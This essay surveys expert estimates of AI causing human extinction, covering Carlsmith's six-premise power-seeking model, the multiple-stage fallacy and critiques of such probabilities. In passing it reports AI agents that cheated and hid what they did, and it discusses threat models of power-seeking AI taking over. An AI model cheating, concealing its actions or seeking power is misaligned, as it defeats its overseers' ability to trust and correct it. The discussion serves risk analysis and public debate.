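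Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance was not unreasonable, since people have never created anything that might soon be smarter than they are. But International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimates the chance is at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

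Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits its sample is unrepresentative because it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to accept.

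Alex Turner put his P(Doom) at 25% when Shapira interviewed him after he left DeepMind, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. In October he told an audience in New Delhi that the chance was one in three. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* presents this as the chance of human extinction within a decade, though he added that "it depends on what we do next". NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* reports a broader event, extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation, and says he called the figure an intuitive assessment, not the output of a model. He based it on companies' inability to tell what priorities their training produces, on agents that had cheated and hidden what they did, and on the possibility that AI will improve itself faster than people can follow.

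Max Tegmark's estimate assumes a completely unfettered race that produces billions of superintelligent robots. In that case, he told CBS News, the chance of losing control in the next few decades is "way above 50%". If he thought such a race had a 30% chance of happening, it would add at least 15 percentage points to his overall estimate, and he might be fairly optimistic about the other 70% of cases.

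People also use the word "doom" for events of very different severity. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. In 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover in which most people die, which implies about a 50% chance that most people would survive a takeover.

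### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* splits the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability (%) |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI agents that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks | 65 |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80 |
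| Agents that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that do but still seem worth using | 40 |
| Some agents in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 |
| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40 |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity could have achieved | 95 |

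The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%. In 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. A modest change is enough to do that, since raising only the two 40% premises to 60% gives 11.6%. Other people who worked through the same six premises reached very different estimates. Nate Soares of MIRI got more than 77%, while David Thorstad, who criticised the theorems on power-seeking, got about 0.00002%. Carlsmith's method helps locate such disagreements but doesn't resolve them.

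Soares thinks multiplying probabilities this way usually makes the answer too low. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky's example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

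A calculation shows what can go wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that each of six steps has a 90% probability and an even chance that each has a 10% probability. Every step on its own then looks like 50%, and multiplying gives 1.6%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27

Each step that happens is evidence that the steps are easy, so the later ones deserve much more than 50%.

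Detailed stories can push estimates too high. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group gave 0.47% to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of US-Soviet relations. The second event includes the first, so it can't be more likely, but the invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine. Similarly, a goal such as saving the climate makes a story about AI causing human extinction more convincing by giving the machine an understandable motive, but it also adds another condition that has to hold.

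### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. No past cases resemble extinction by AI, so forecasters cannot estimate its probability the way insurers estimate the risk of a car crash, from millions of similar drivers. They also have no theory from which to calculate it, as astronomers calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think looks more rigorous than it is when expressed as a number.

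A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, because it mostly comes from events that are not very rare. If 100 unrelated events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them will. In that case, a forecaster who correctly said 1% for each would look no better than one who said 0.1%. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction. Even the outcome would show little about whether an estimate was right, since, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, extinction can occur after a low estimate and survival after a high one.

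The blogger Scott Alexander had defended probabilities for one-off events a few months earlier, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argued that a number expresses how strongly someone believes something more clearly than a word such as "unlikely", and that some people who put numbers on many unique events are right about as often as they claim. He also thought people could reasonably give a number without knowing much, since someone who knows nothing about a question and someone who has studied it for years can both reasonably say 50%.

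That is a good defence of stating the numbers, but it doesn't answer most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because a rule that depends on the difference between 1% and 10% needs estimates accurate enough to distinguish them. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives an example of such a rule, saying that many frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and would normally require action. However, a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide how much to spend on safety, and any amount implies some view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates. The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates is a good reason to want such policies, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

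### High risk, unlikely story

A person who accepts one of the high estimates can still think the climate or nuclear version very unlikely. One can write its probability as

P(AI catastrophe) × P(it happens in this way, given a catastrophe)

If Turner's one in three is right, and one AI catastrophe in a hundred would come from a self-trained system with a goal about carbon dioxide or nuclear war, the chance of that kind of catastrophe is about 0.3%. The one in a hundred is invented, but many people who worry about AI would have reason to choose a small number. Turner's theorems suggest that power is useful for a very wide range of goals, so his concern doesn't depend on any particular one. Soares expects training to produce goals that nobody chose. Carlsmith's six premises don't mention a final goal or self-training.

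Part of the broad figure also comes from outcomes in which people lose control but survive, as in Christiano's estimates. Those outcomes don't count toward this forecast, which requires the AI to remove people.

The share could be larger than one in a hundred if governments gave powerful systems lasting responsibility for the climate or for nuclear defence. Silver and Sutton have already suggested rewarding an agent according to carbon dioxide levels. The system would still have to keep the goal it was given, and many people with the highest estimates doubt that developers know how to ensure that.
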